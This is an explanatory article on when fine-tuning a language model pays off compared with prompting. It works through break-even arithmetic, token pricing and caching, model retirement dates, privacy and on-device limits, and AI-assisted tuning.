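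*When to fine-tune and when not to*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that fine-tuning is valuable but that many teams using it could probably get good results with simpler methods, such as longer prompts.

These figures don't measure the share of deployed systems that use a tuned model. OpenAI counted models trained, many of which may never have been used, and Microsoft counted customers and tokens without giving totals for untuned models. Microsoft's numbers suggest heavy use by a small group. If 1,000 customers shared 2 trillion tokens, they would average 2 billion each, enough for 2 million requests of 1,000 tokens.

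### When a tuned model pays for itself

Heavy users have more reason to tune because they can spread the cost over more requests. If a tuned model does the job as well as a prompted one, the number of requests needed to recover the cost is

break-even requests = cost of tuning ÷ (cost per prompted request − cost per tuned request).

Suppose tuning costs $20,000, a large prompted model costs 2 cents per request and a small tuned one costs 0.2 cents. The tuned model then saves 1.8 cents per request, so a firm recovers the cost of tuning after about 1.1 million requests. At Indeed's 20 million messages a month, that would take less than two days. A firm that sorts 2,000 emails a day would need about 18 months.

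Computing is often a small part of the cost of tuning. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) listed training for the open model Qwen3-8B at $0.44 per million tokens from mid-July 2026. Thinking Machines has since cut its prices. At the July price, three passes over 5,000 emails of 320 tokens each would have cost about $2. Most of the hypothetical $20,000 would pay people to collect and check labels, test the model and connect it to the firm's systems. To reduce that work, OpenAI recommends perfecting a prompt for a large model and then training a smaller one on the large model's best answers.

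The firm may also have to repeat the work when the provider retires the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano in April 2025 and set its retirement for October 2026, 18 months later. If the email firm's model had the same lifespan, the firm would break even just as the model stopped working. A second round should cost less, because the firm can reuse its labelled emails. With an open-weight model, the firm can keep its copy as long as it likes.

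A cheaper general model can also come out before the savings from tuning have covered its cost. Suppose that, after six months, a new model can do the job from a prompt for 1 cent per email. At 60,000 emails a month, the firm has saved $6,480 by then. Tuning now saves only 0.8 cents per email compared with the new model, so recovering the remaining $13,520 takes another 28 months.

Caching has made prompts cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the unchanging part of a prompt and charges less when the customer reuses it. In 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic described a cached prompt full of examples as an alternative to fine-tuning, with "basically zero cost/latency increase", in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

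Actual prices show how much this matters. Suppose each email has 300 tokens, the answer has 20, and the firm's rules and examples take 2,000. The tuned model needs only the email. In 2024, OpenAI charged $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for a tuned GPT-4o. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* lists GPT-5.5 in August 2026 at $5 and $30, with cached input at $0.50, and GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 and $4.50, with cached input at $0.075. Without any written reasoning before the answer, the costs are:

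| Option | Cost per email | Emails needed for a tuned GPT-4o to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no caching | 1.21 cents | 1.9 million |
| GPT-5.5, rules cached | 0.31 cents | 12 million |
| GPT-5.4 mini, rules cached | 0.05 cents | Never |
| Tuned GPT-4o | 0.14 cents | — |

OpenAI's statement that prompting is cheaper can be right even though its best model costs more per token than the tuned model did. Whether prompting is cheaper depends on caching and on whether a small new model can do the job. The tuned GPT-4o also cost 50% more than the price for untuned GPT-4o given in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. A much smaller tuned open-weight model would compete better with GPT-5.4 mini.

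A fair comparison is therefore between the tuned model and the cheapest prompted system that does the job well enough. For a banking test in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model and, in one version, sent difficult cases to a larger model. If similar changes cut the hypothetical 2-cent request to 7% of its price, it would cost 0.14 cents, less than the tuned model's 0.2 cents. Nambiar's costs exclude developers' time, which a firm would have to count for both prompting and fine-tuning.

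These calculations also limit what anyone can infer from sales about what fine-tuning can do. If tuning would raise a small charity's accuracy in filing 5,000 letters a year from 90% to 99%, and correcting a misfiled letter costs $1, tuning would save $450 a year, and the charity wouldn't pay $20,000 for it. Indeed, however, could have good reason to tune a model for a job that a prompted one already did perfectly. Sales depend on which uses customers consider worth the price, so they can rise or fall without any change in what fine-tuning can do.

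### Reasons that survive a better model

Better general models do most to weaken the case for fine-tuning when a firm wants higher accuracy on a common task or answers in a fixed format. For example, a firm can instruct GPT-5.5 to return one of five folder names instead of training a model to do it. But some customers still find prompts inadequate. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one developer reported tuning GPT-4.1 to give a character a consistent personality because a prompt with retrieved background material was not enough.

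Price and speed remain reasons to fine-tune a small model as long as it needs training to match a large one at the firm's task. A small model does less computation per token, and a tuned one can also work without a long prompt. New general models that are small and cheap reduce this advantage, as GPT-5.4 mini does in the email example.

Privacy is mainly a reason for a firm to run a model on its own machines, which it can do with an open-weight model without tuning it. Tuning becomes useful because the models a firm can afford to run itself are often weaker than the best ones it can rent. The size limit is much stricter on a phone. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 4 billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes, while one with 594 billion takes up about 300. A phone can't hold the larger model, so improvements in models of that size don't help there.

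Private conventions also remain a reason to fine-tune when they exist only as a pattern in past decisions, as with the tuned specialists that had learned a labeller's habits. A firm that can write its conventions down can put them in a prompt instead, and the choice between prompting and fine-tuning then depends on price.

Stronger models may also make tuning cheaper. In November 2026, Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion weights that can train other models. According to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the model wrote its own tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes while tuning Qwen3.5-4B. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, and the tuned model's error on new data was about 15% lower than the original's. A firm that saved 1.8 cents per request would recover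 the $426 after about 24,000 requests.

Inkling 2 Small is stronger than its predecessor and was also easier to tune. In the company's own tests on an investment-analysis task, it needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning to match the score its predecessor reached after 200, and it finished with a higher score.
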